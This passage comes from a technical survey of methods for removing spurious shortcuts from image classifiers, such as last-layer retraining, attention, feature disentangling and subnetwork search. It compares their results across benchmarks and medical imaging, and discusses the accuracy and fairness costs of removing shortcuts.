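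Chew and Wang then compared accuracy on six test sets, two of which are new here. Spawrious contains generated photographs of dogs, with the background as a shortcut for the breed. Spuco-Animals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, also with background shortcuts. The table gives average accuracy on test images in the minority groups, where the shortcut correlation doesn't hold.

| Test set | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR | Attention |
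|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

These figures aren't comparable with the worst-group accuracies reported in other studies, because they average over the minority groups and the networks started from random weights. Chew and Wang also changed the training sets, for instance by making the two kinds of bird equally common in Waterbirds. If a method didn't use the separate balanced set of 1,000 images, they added those images to its training data.

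Attention beat DFR on all six test sets, by between 1.2 and 4.0 points. Group DRO did better than attention on Waterbirds, and training on a group-balanced subset did slightly better on Spawrious, with 98.8%. On Dominoes, attention almost eliminated reliance on the digit but raised accuracy by only 3.4 points over DFR, probably because most of the remaining errors come from photographs that are hard to classify.

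The advantage over DFR persisted with a larger network, with pretrained weights and with a weaker correlation. But attention can help only if the two signals are at least partly in different parts of the image. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, attention did about as well as DFR.

### Removing background information from frozen features

Another approach is to delete the shortcut from the features and keep everything else. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tried this on Waterbirds with almost ideal information: the background type of every training image and a mask showing which pixels belonged to the bird. The features came from pretrained networks that had never been trained on Waterbirds.

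They scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to the bird's pixels than to the background's, then fitted a linear classifier to only the highest-scoring features on the biased training set. With a ResNet-50, this improved worst-group accuracy but left it far below what balanced data allowed. With DINOv2, it made the results worse. DINOv2's feature scores varied less than the ResNet-50's, which suggests that most of its features respond to both the bird and the background.

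Darbinyan and colleagues next looked for a linear transformation that would separate the two. They trained an autoencoder, a model that encodes its input and reconstructs it, to split the features into three parts. One part is trained to predict the bird, another is trained to predict the background, and the third contains whatever else is needed to reconstruct the input. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

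| Features given to the classifier | Images used to fit it | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | Biased | 60.2% |
| The 100 most focused on the bird | Biased | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | Biased | 78.7% |
| Bird part, reduced to its 20 main directions | Biased | 81.7% |
| All | Balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

The autoencoder closed most of the gap with a linear transformation, so the bird and the background in this ResNet-50 were mostly mixed in a way that a linear layer could undo, like *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*. Individual features were also somewhat specialised. When Darbinyan and colleagues rotated the feature space at random before scoring, which mixes all the features, selecting the best ones no longer helped.

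The 82.9% they call an upper bound is one only for classifiers like theirs, which had no penalty on large weights. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by applying DFR to a frozen ResNet-50 that was also pretrained on ImageNet. Overfitting may therefore explain some of the apparent difficulty of removing the background. The autoencoder also needs a group label for every training image, which is more information than DFR requires.

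A simpler method is to find the direction that best predicts the background and remove it from the features. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) explains why this can also remove information about the bird when the bird and the background are correlated. A classifier trained to predict the background will also use the bird as evidence.

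Suppose an extractor produces *c* and *s* as separate numbers, with some noise, and the background classifier gives them weights of 1 and 3. Removing that direction leaves only the combination at right angles to it, 3*c* − *s*. This removes some of the information about the bird and still leaves some about the background, which now has a negative weight. Darbinyan and colleagues reduced this problem by training their autoencoder on data resampled to make all four groups the same size.

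### Why networks on bit strings looked cleaner

Qiu and colleagues trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which the core feature and the shortcut occupied different entries, and found that separate sets of neurons learned the two. The separate entries can't fully explain this, because the digit and the photograph in Dominoes don't share any pixels either. The architecture probably matters too. In their two-layer network, each neuron has its own weight for every entry, so it can respond to the core entries and ignore the rest. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so a filter that detects curved edges responds to a handwritten 0 as well as to a wheel, and average pooling then combines the two responses.

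The studies also used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Qiu and colleagues found a small overlap on Dominoes between the features a last layer used for each task, whereas Chew and Wang measured what each feature responds to. Fitting the last layer and testing it on new contradicting examples is a more direct way to predict whether last-layer retraining will work than either measure.

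### Using earlier layers

If the last layers lose or distort core information, a classifier could use the output of an earlier layer instead. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network and chose the layer that did best on a validation set. When they fitted the classifiers only to the original biased training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4% with the final features and 87.1% with the best earlier layer. On CelebA, the corresponding accuracies were 56.0% and 82.0%.

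On Waterbirds, this wasn't because the final features lacked information about the bird. When Uselis and Oh fit the classifiers on the validation images, the final features reached 93.9% and those one layer earlier reached 94.0%. The earlier layer was clearly better when the classifier was trained on biased data or on very few of the validation images.

Memorisation may explain the advantage of earlier layers when the data is biased. For each group, Uselis and Oh compared the distances between training and test images with the distances among the training images. In CelebA's rare groups, the training and test images were much further apart in the final features than in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar gap in Waterbirds. This gap causes a last layer fitted to the training images to make errors on test images.

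On coloured digits, by contrast, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final features by 16.8 points even when there were plenty of examples without the training correlation, so the final features seem to have lost some information about the digits or made it harder to decode. Earlier layers may therefore help here, where attention cannot because the shape and the colour are in the same place. But for a vision transformer on the same task, the gain was only 1.1 points.

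This approach needs few or no unbiased images to fit the classifier. With at most 3% of the validation images, earlier layers beat the final features by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on CelebA. However, the best layer varies between datasets, so someone still has to choose it. Uselis and Oh chose it using validation data in which the shortcut was less reliable than in training.

### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

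Another option is to switch off some of the weights and leave the rest unchanged. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, argue that switching off only final features is unlikely to work, because information about the shortcut may be spread across many of them. They therefore search the whole extractor for a subnetwork that performs the task without the shortcut.

Every weight gets a switch, which training gradually pushes to either fully on or fully off. An auxiliary classifier tries to predict the shortcut from the resulting features, and the switches minimise

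task loss + γ × (information that the auxiliary classifier's predictions give about the shortcut)

where γ sets how strongly the search penalises shortcut information. A variant switches off whole neurons or filters instead of single weights.

They tested this on digits with coloured backgrounds, where each of the ten digits had its own colour. When the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, accuracy on unbiased test images was 88.5% for the full network and 97.8% for the subnetwork. When it matched in 99.9%, the full network scored 10.0%, no better than guessing, and the subnetwork only 22.3%. Another method, which trained the whole network with shortcut labels, reached 94.0% at the same 99.9% level. The few images whose colour did not match therefore contained enough information to learn the digits, but standard training apparently did not use it.

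Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a good subnetwork doesn't prove that the original network had learned the core feature. Nahon and colleagues' experiments with shorter training suggest that it had, at least at a 99% correlation. They found no subnetwork that could recognise the digits when the network had been trained for less than one full pass through the data. After ten passes, the full network was 17% accurate and the subnetwork 46%.

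The method's main weakness is that it needs unbiased data. For the coloured digits, Nahon and colleagues created 60,000 unbiased images and used 60% of them to find the subnetwork. Someone with that many unbiased images could train a new network on them instead.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud et al., 2026) removes this requirement by searching with the biased training set and its shortcut labels. The search gives more weight to images that contradict the shortcut. With ten classes and a 99% correlation, each of these images counts about 890 times as much as an aligned one. This reweighting accounts for most of the improvement on the coloured digits. Penalising shortcut information mainly makes the subnetwork smaller.

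The two studies can be compared on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes where the shortcut is a type of image damage, such as blur or fog. Both used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The figures for standard training come from the 2026 study, and the corresponding figures in the 2024 study are slightly lower.

| Aligned training images | Standard training | Subnetwork found with unbiased data | Subnetwork found with biased data | The same, after fine-tuning |
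|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 33.4% | 59.2% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 26.9% | 57.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| 99.5% | 22.0% | 52.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

With unbiased data, the search found a much better subnetwork at every correlation, but with biased data it found nothing better than the original network when the correlation was 99% or higher. A good subnetwork therefore existed in those cases, but the search lacked suitable data to find it. Fine-tuning the subnetwork's weights on the reweighted training set recovered part of the difference, but that no longer leaves the weights unchanged.

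De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried the search on CelebA without shortcut labels. They trained a second network for a single pass and used its predictions as guesses of the shortcut value. In the best three runs, average accuracy on unbiased test data rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, or to 85.1% when they chose the subnetwork without an unbiased validation set. These guesses are useful only if the second network learns the shortcut before the core feature.

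## What removing a shortcut costs in accuracy

Successfully removing a shortcut can still lower a classifier's accuracy on some data. In the earlier two-cue example, switching from the background to the bird's shape lowers mean accuracy from 95% to 90% on data like the training set, but raises it from 50% to 90% on balanced data.

### When a cost is unavoidable

Accuracy falls five points in this example because the shape leaves some doubt about the label, and the background removes part of that doubt wherever the correlation holds. No classifier that ignores the background can exceed 90%, so the loss isn't a fault of the retraining. Whether ignoring the background is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. If a share π of the images there are aligned, following the background gives an accuracy of π, while following the shape always gives 90%. Retraining therefore raises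 mean accuracy when more than 10% of images contradict the shortcut.

Real photographs vary in how clearly they show the core feature. Suppose half the pictures are clear and half are unclear. The shape predicts the correct label in 99% of the clear pictures and 70% of the unclear ones, while the background predicts it in 90% of each group. The most accurate classifier then uses the shape in clear pictures and the background in unclear ones.

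| Classifier | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of both cues | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Shape only | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The whole ten-point drop in accuracy comes from the unclear pictures. Sharper images or a better feature extractor would reduce it, but a better way of fitting the last layer would not. When features are entangled, accuracy drops further because removing the shortcut also removes some of the core information.

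### A loss even when the core features are sufficient

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the core features fully determine the label and are left intact. This can happen when there are fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the shortcut affects which set training selects.

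In Khani and Liang's simplest example, the model predicts a number instead of a class. The target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are core features, and the shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. They assume that training finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in some settings.

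Without the shortcut, that fit gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0. With the shortcut, it gives *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Since *s* contains *z*₂, the prediction is now

*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂

The training example contains no information about the weight on *z*₂, but the shortcut supplies a guess of α. The true weight is 2, so this guess is better than a guess of 0 if α is between 0 and 4, and worse outside that range.

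With more features, the guess can be good for some groups and bad for others. Khani and Liang add a third feature, so that *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. In the only training example, *z*₁ is still the only nonzero feature.

| | Effective weight on *z*₂ | Effective weight on *z*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 |
| Model with the shortcut | 2 | −2 |
| Model without the shortcut | 0 | 0 |

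Removing the shortcut increases the error for a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₂ and reduces it for a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₃. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups, but its estimated weights give this result.)

Khani and Liang prove that removing the shortcut can raise or lower the error even when the training and test data are balanced so that shortcut and label are independent. The weight on the shortcut also depends on the core features of the training examples, so it can be nonzero. This result is relevant to DFR because DFR often fits more features than it has balanced images. The proof doesn't cover DFR directly, because DFR penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

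They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether someone is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of the data | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
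| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but one group gained 26 points and another lost 11. If all four groups counted equally, mean accuracy would rise from 73.3% to 77.6%. The experiment tests a weak form of removal, however, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs given to both networks. The only thing removed was the earrings label, which the first network received as an additional input and the second did not.

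More data should reduce this kind of loss, because it leaves fewer weights undetermined. In a similar experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

Unlabelled data can also help recover lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label 50,000 more examples, then trained a model without the shortcut on these and the original labels. On CelebA, this raised mean accuracy to 83.2%, recovering most of the overall loss, while accuracy for people wearing only earrings remained at 58.7%. On the digit pairs, mean accuracy recovered fully, but accuracy on contradicting examples fell from 64.1% to 56.7%, close to the 53.4% of the model with the shortcut. Training on a biased model's labels risks reproducing its mistakes, and in the linear theory the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one.

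### One repair, two averages

The choice of average can also turn a loss in accuracy into a gain on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues report mean accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and DFR lowers this mean on both image benchmarks.

| Method | Mean accuracy, Waterbirds | Mean accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 88.0% |
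| Group DRO | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 94.2% | 91.3% |

Just Train Twice and group DRO, which train the whole network, also lose accuracy, so the cost isn't specific to last-layer retraining.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated DFR on Waterbirds and reported the accuracy of every group, so the two averages can be compared for the same networks. The mean weighted by each group's share of the training data is calculated here from those accuracies.

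| | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Mean, weighted as in training | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Mean on the test set, with balanced backgrounds | 91.2% | 93.5% |

DFR lowers these networks' accuracy by almost three points on one average and raises it by more than two on the other. A paper that gave only the second average could truthfully report no loss of accuracy. With these group accuracies, DFR has a higher mean than the original networks once about 30% of images contradict the shortcut. This threshold is well above the 10% in the two-cue example because the original networks already classified most contradicting images correctly, which left DFR less room to improve.

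On CelebA, DFR raised accuracy for blond men by 41 points, but they make up less than 1% of the training images, so this gain adds only about a third of a point to the weighted mean. The mean still fell by four points, so DFR caused roughly 12 additional errors among other people for every additional blond man it classified correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and whom they affect, which neither average measures.

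Some of this loss probably doesn't come from removing the shortcut. About 15% of people in CelebA's training set are blond, compared with half in DFR's group-balanced data. By Bayes' rule, this change alone adds log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 to the log-odds of "blond" for every image, so the classifier mislabels more of the non-blond majority as blond. Subtracting the same amount from the retrained classifier's score should recover some mean accuracy without restoring the weight on gender, but it would also make the classifier miss more blond people, including blond men.

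### Retraining for shape on ImageNet

Texture is a harder case because it often does help identify an object. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network's last layer on repainted images, both alone and mixed with the originals, and also measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table again shows shape answers as a share of all shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images. ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur.

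| Images used to fit the last layer | Shape answers | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Repainted images and photographs | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Retraining the last layer on repainted images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 11 points. Much of that loss was avoidable, since retraining on the mixed data lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points and still achieved nearly three quarters of the increase in shape answers. The mixed data also gave the best results on renditions and damaged photographs. One likely reason for the larger loss is that a last layer fitted only to repainted images is poorly suited to photographs of any kind, which would also explain why it did worse on ImageNet-C.

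Training the entire network on repainted images lowered ImageNet accuracy even more, to 60.3%. A network trained on both repainted images and photographs, then fine-tuned on photographs, had the best ImageNet accuracy, at 76.8%, but gave only 20.5% shape answers. It may have learned better shape features, but fine-tuning on photographs would have done little to make its last layer favour them.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

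Le and colleagues also tested DFR on classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign. They used 20,394 photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a public archive. Nearly half of the benign lesions, 8,349 of 17,881, have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them. None of the 2,513 malignant lesions do, so every lesion with a patch in the training data is benign.

This left one group empty. Le and colleagues filled it by pasting patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. They then fitted DFR's last layer to the validation set, which had 60 images in each of the four groups. The table gives averages over five runs.

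| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Mean on the test set | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Among lesions without a patch, the share of cancers missed fell from 36% to 14%, but the share of harmless lesions labelled malignant rose from 6% to 22%. With the archive's mix of harmless and malignant lesions, that is about three extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The ratio would be higher in a clinic where a smaller share of lesions is malignant.

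This trade-off probably comes more from class balance than from the patches. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, compared with half of the validation images. By Bayes' rule, this difference adds about 2.0 to the log-odds of "malignant". In training, all malignant lesions lack a patch but only 54% of benign ones do, so the absence of a patch is weak evidence of cancer, adding about 0.6 to the log-odds. A classifier that stopped using patches would therefore label fewer lesions without a patch malignant, whereas DFR labelled more. A comparison at an equal false-alarm rate would separate the effect of class balance from that of removing the shortcut.

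The results for pasted patches are also odd. If the original network had treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, adding one should have made it miss more cancers, but its accuracy hardly changed (64.4% without a patch and 65.0% with one). After retraining, it recognised cancers with a pasted patch much better than cancers without one. All the pasted patches were on malignant lesions, while the patches on benign lesions were real. The new last layer may therefore have learned to recognise traces of the pasting, which would be a new shortcut. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well would test this.

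There was also little data. Delzer and Bender warn that when every group is cut to the size of the smallest, the few remaining images may not represent their groups well. With 240 images for 2,048 features, DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin task, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. It may have discarded useful information about lesions along with the patches.

#### What the neurons respond to

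To see whether DFR had removed the influence of the patches, Le and colleagues used activation maps, which colour the parts of an image where a feature, or a weighted sum of features, is most active. After retraining, the maps for the whole network focused more on the lesion, but in some images the patch was still highlighted. They then examined individual neurons in the last layer of the feature extractor and found three kinds:

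- Core-only neurons respond to the lesion even when a patch is present. Le and colleagues found them among the neurons with large weights after DFR.
- Shortcut-only neurons respond to patches, or to irrelevant areas such as the edges of the image. They found these among the neurons whose weights DFR had set to zero.
- Mixed neurons respond to the lesion when it appears alone but switch to the patch when there is one. DFR kept some of these.

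The mixed neurons fit the earlier evidence of entanglement. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scored each neuron's dependence on shortcuts and also found that networks separate shortcuts only partly, and that how much they do so varies by architecture.

However, the maps are weak evidence that the retrained classifier still relies on patches. They show where a neuron is active, but not how much the prediction would change without the patch. Le and colleagues show selected examples and don't count how many neurons of each kind DFR kept. They acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises a broader doubt about explanations computed after training. A more direct test would be to remove a real patch from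 an image and record the change in the score.

### Debiased models at new hospitals

A medical model may also have to work on patients and equipment unlike those it was trained on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on X-rays from five other collections. They compared standard training with five other methods, including group DRO but not last-layer retraining. The possible shortcuts were the patient's age, sex and race. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the more harmful kind of error, such as missing a disease.

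On patients from the same hospital, standard training led to a 20-point difference in the rate of missed enlarged hearts between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN, a method that trains the extractor to hide the patient's group, closed this gap with a similar AUC. But AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't reflect a loss caused by raising or lowering every score by the same amount.

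Other measures did get worse. In recognising X-rays without disease, fairer models had lower average precision, meaning that a smaller share of the patients they marked as healthy were actually healthy. The reliability of their predicted probabilities also differed more between groups, so a hospital that uses those probabilities to decide who gets care could treat groups less equally after debiasing.

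Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC at the new hospitals too, but fairness often didn't carry over. Yang and colleagues compared fairness in Boston and elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three others the correlation was positive but weak.

One reason is that moving a network to a new hospital can raise its error rate more for one group than another. On X-rays from Stanford, where it was developed, a network with standard training wrongly declared women and men healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, a gap that testing at Stanford could not have revealed.

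Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' groups gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best. Last-layer retraining leaves the features unchanged, so it doesn't provide this benefit. But hiding information about patients isn't always desirable. Sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk, and Yang and colleagues note that a model should weight it according to its true effect.

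#### Information that a model contains and information it uses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much classification performance falls when such information is removed from frozen features (*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*). They used six pretrained networks and 230,697 X-rays from the same Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from the attribute, then fitted new classifiers for ten findings. The last column of the table shows the average fall in AUC.

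| Attribute removed | AUC for decoding it from the original features | Cost in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode, but removing it reduced accuracy by far the most. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding, measured as the absolute value of their log odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in accuracy loss. This fits the two-cue example, where a cue's weight also depends on how well it predicts the label.

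Removing information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and age together lowered AUC by 0.026 without narrowing the gaps between the sexes or between age groups. These attributes aren't shortcuts in the way a patch is, because heart failure can cause some of the findings. The removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still decode sex and race afterwards. Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether the pattern holds at other hospitals.

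*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026) reports that debiasing a pneumonia detector preserved its overall performance and reduced the excess of false alarms among women, but widened the gap between the sexes in the share of pneumonia cases detected. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026), a review, concludes that success on a developer's own test data doesn't establish that the improvement will hold at other institutions.

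#### When the average at a new hospital misleads

Testing a model at a new hospital is better than testing it only where its training data came from, but a single average can still hide the harm shortcuts cause. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks on four collections of X-rays to tell images with a finding from those without one, then tested them on a fifth. Networks that were more accurate on familiar data were usually also more accurate on the new collection, with a correlation of 0.86. People often take this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

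Salaudeen and colleagues then searched the new collection for a subset of images on which the relationship was as negative as possible. They found one with 55,000 of the 71,433 images and a correlation of −0.60, meaning that networks that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images.

A search like this could exploit chance, but they measured the correlation on networks the search hadn't used. Choosing images at random, or choosing those most networks misclassified, didn't produce a strong negative correlation. But a correlation doesn't show how large the harm is. Accuracy on the whole collection still rose, so the gains on the other 16,433 images must have outweighed the losses on the 55,000, and the average loss per image was probably small.

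This is also a reason to be cautious about choosing a feature extractor by its ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy was a good guide on most of Izmailov and colleagues' datasets, but not on their chest X-rays.

### Repairs that cost almost nothing

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) reduced the influence of hundreds of shortcuts in ImageNet networks with hardly any loss of accuracy. One of these shortcuts is the bird feeder, which appears in many training pictures of hummingbirds. Networks label pictures of a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird.

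Their method, SpuFix, changes how a trained network calculates the score for a class:

1. For each training image of the class, multiply every feature by its weight in the last layer. These products, plus a constant, add up to the score.
2. Find the main directions in which the products vary across the images. Each direction makes its own contribution to the score, and for hummingbirds one of them corresponds to feeders.
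3. Have a person look at ten directions for each class and mark those that show something other than the object.
4. Subtract the contribution of each marked direction from the score whenever that contribution is positive.

The search used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to images, because its features are easier to visualise. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and identified 322 shortcuts in 233 classes. To transfer the correction to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with the marked direction. This requires no new labels or retraining.

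The test for reliance uses 75 images for each of 100 shortcuts, all showing the shortcut without the object. The score is the AUC for distinguishing these images from real pictures of the class, so a network that ignores the shortcuts should score close to 1.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, before and after | Shortcut score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
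| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

Even the 0.6-point loss on the first network isn't entirely a disadvantage, because the original network labeled some test pictures correctly from the surroundings alone. In these pictures, from classes such as "puck", cropping had removed the object.

Accuracy falls only slightly, partly because hummingbirds are usually visible in pictures labelled "hummingbird", so the feeder adds little information. SpuFix also leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged, whereas DFR refits every weight on a small sample and changes the balance of the classes. But for the strongest networks, most of the gap between their original shortcut scores and 1 remained after the correction, so these results don't show how much accuracy would fall if the shortcut were removed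 completely.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report cases where retraining lowered accuracy only slightly. On a sentence-pair task, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, while mean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%. On nine broad ImageNet classes, fitting the last layer to both original photographs and photographs with swapped backgrounds mostly preserved accuracy on the originals. They attribute the small loss to the fact that backgrounds help identify the object.

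Adding data can sometimes improve fairness and accuracy together. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports gains in both from generated X-rays. This is compatible with an unavoidable loss of accuracy from ignoring a useful shortcut, because additional images can also improve the core features, making the shortcut less useful.

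## Several shortcuts at once and shortcuts nobody has named

Removing one shortcut can make a classifier less accurate on images where a different shortcut favors the wrong class. This can happen even if the classifier gives the second shortcut no more weight than before, because the first may have favored the correct class on those images and outweighed the second.

Adding a third cue to the earlier two-cue example shows this. Suppose a car's shape points to the correct body type 90% of the time, the background and a nearby object each do so 95% of the time, and the cues err independently. The weights are still 2.2 for the shape and 2.9 for each shortcut, and balancing the backgrounds within each class removes only the background's weight. The table shows the log-odds of the correct label when the shape is right. A negative number means the car is misclassified.

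| Misleading shortcuts | Original data | Backgrounds balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background only | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Object only | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

After the backgrounds are balanced, the classifier misclassifies cars that have a typical background but an unusual object beside them. It used to classify these cars correctly because their shape and the background together outweighed the object.

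In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that the same arithmetic holds for linear models with any number of independent shortcuts. Removing a shortcut that pointed to a group's correct label makes the model misclassify that group if its score was positive but no larger than the shortcut's contribution. The worst group never gets worse, because every remaining shortcut points to the wrong label there. Some shortcuts can remain, as long as the core feature outweighs their combined contribution.

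To test this on photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a watermark that matched the label in 90% of the training images. Giving every training image a random background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But on images where only the watermark didn't match the label, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermarks instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background didn't match. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

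Retraining only the last layer on edited images still reached 95.7%, so the features of this ImageNet-pretrained network already contained most of the information needed. But a ResNet-18 was also trained from random weights to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts that each predicted the label better than the animal did. Its worst-group accuracy was 19.0% after last-layer retraining and 71.3% after retraining the whole network, which suggests that the original feature extractor had learned little about the animals.

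### Whac-A-Mole on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues had already measured this effect and named it after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. On UrbanCars, they tested the same methods with labels for both shortcuts and with labels for only one. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy is above or below the mean accuracy with groups weighted as in training. "Balanced subset" means training the whole network on groups of equal size.

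| Method | Shortcut labels | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced subset | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced subset | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| DFR | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| DFR | Both | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

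Balancing only the backgrounds more than tripled the drop in accuracy caused by an unusual object. Li and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the object, but accuracy can't show whether the network gave the object more weight or the background merely stopped overriding it. Both may have happened, since learning the object helps a network more when it can no longer use the background.

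Using both labels avoids the problem but leaves very little data. Li and colleagues have 4,000 training images of each type of car, and both shortcuts mislead in only 10 images per type. Cutting all eight groups to that size leaves 80 images, compared with 800 when only the backgrounds are balanced. Mean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Each further shortcut of the same strength would make the smallest group another 20 times smaller.

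Even with labels for both shortcuts, DFR classified fewer than half of the cars correctly when both shortcuts were misleading. Alavi, however, reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% for DFR on the same dataset. The two studies may have fitted the last layer to different data, which matters a lot because the training set has so few cars with two misleading shortcuts.

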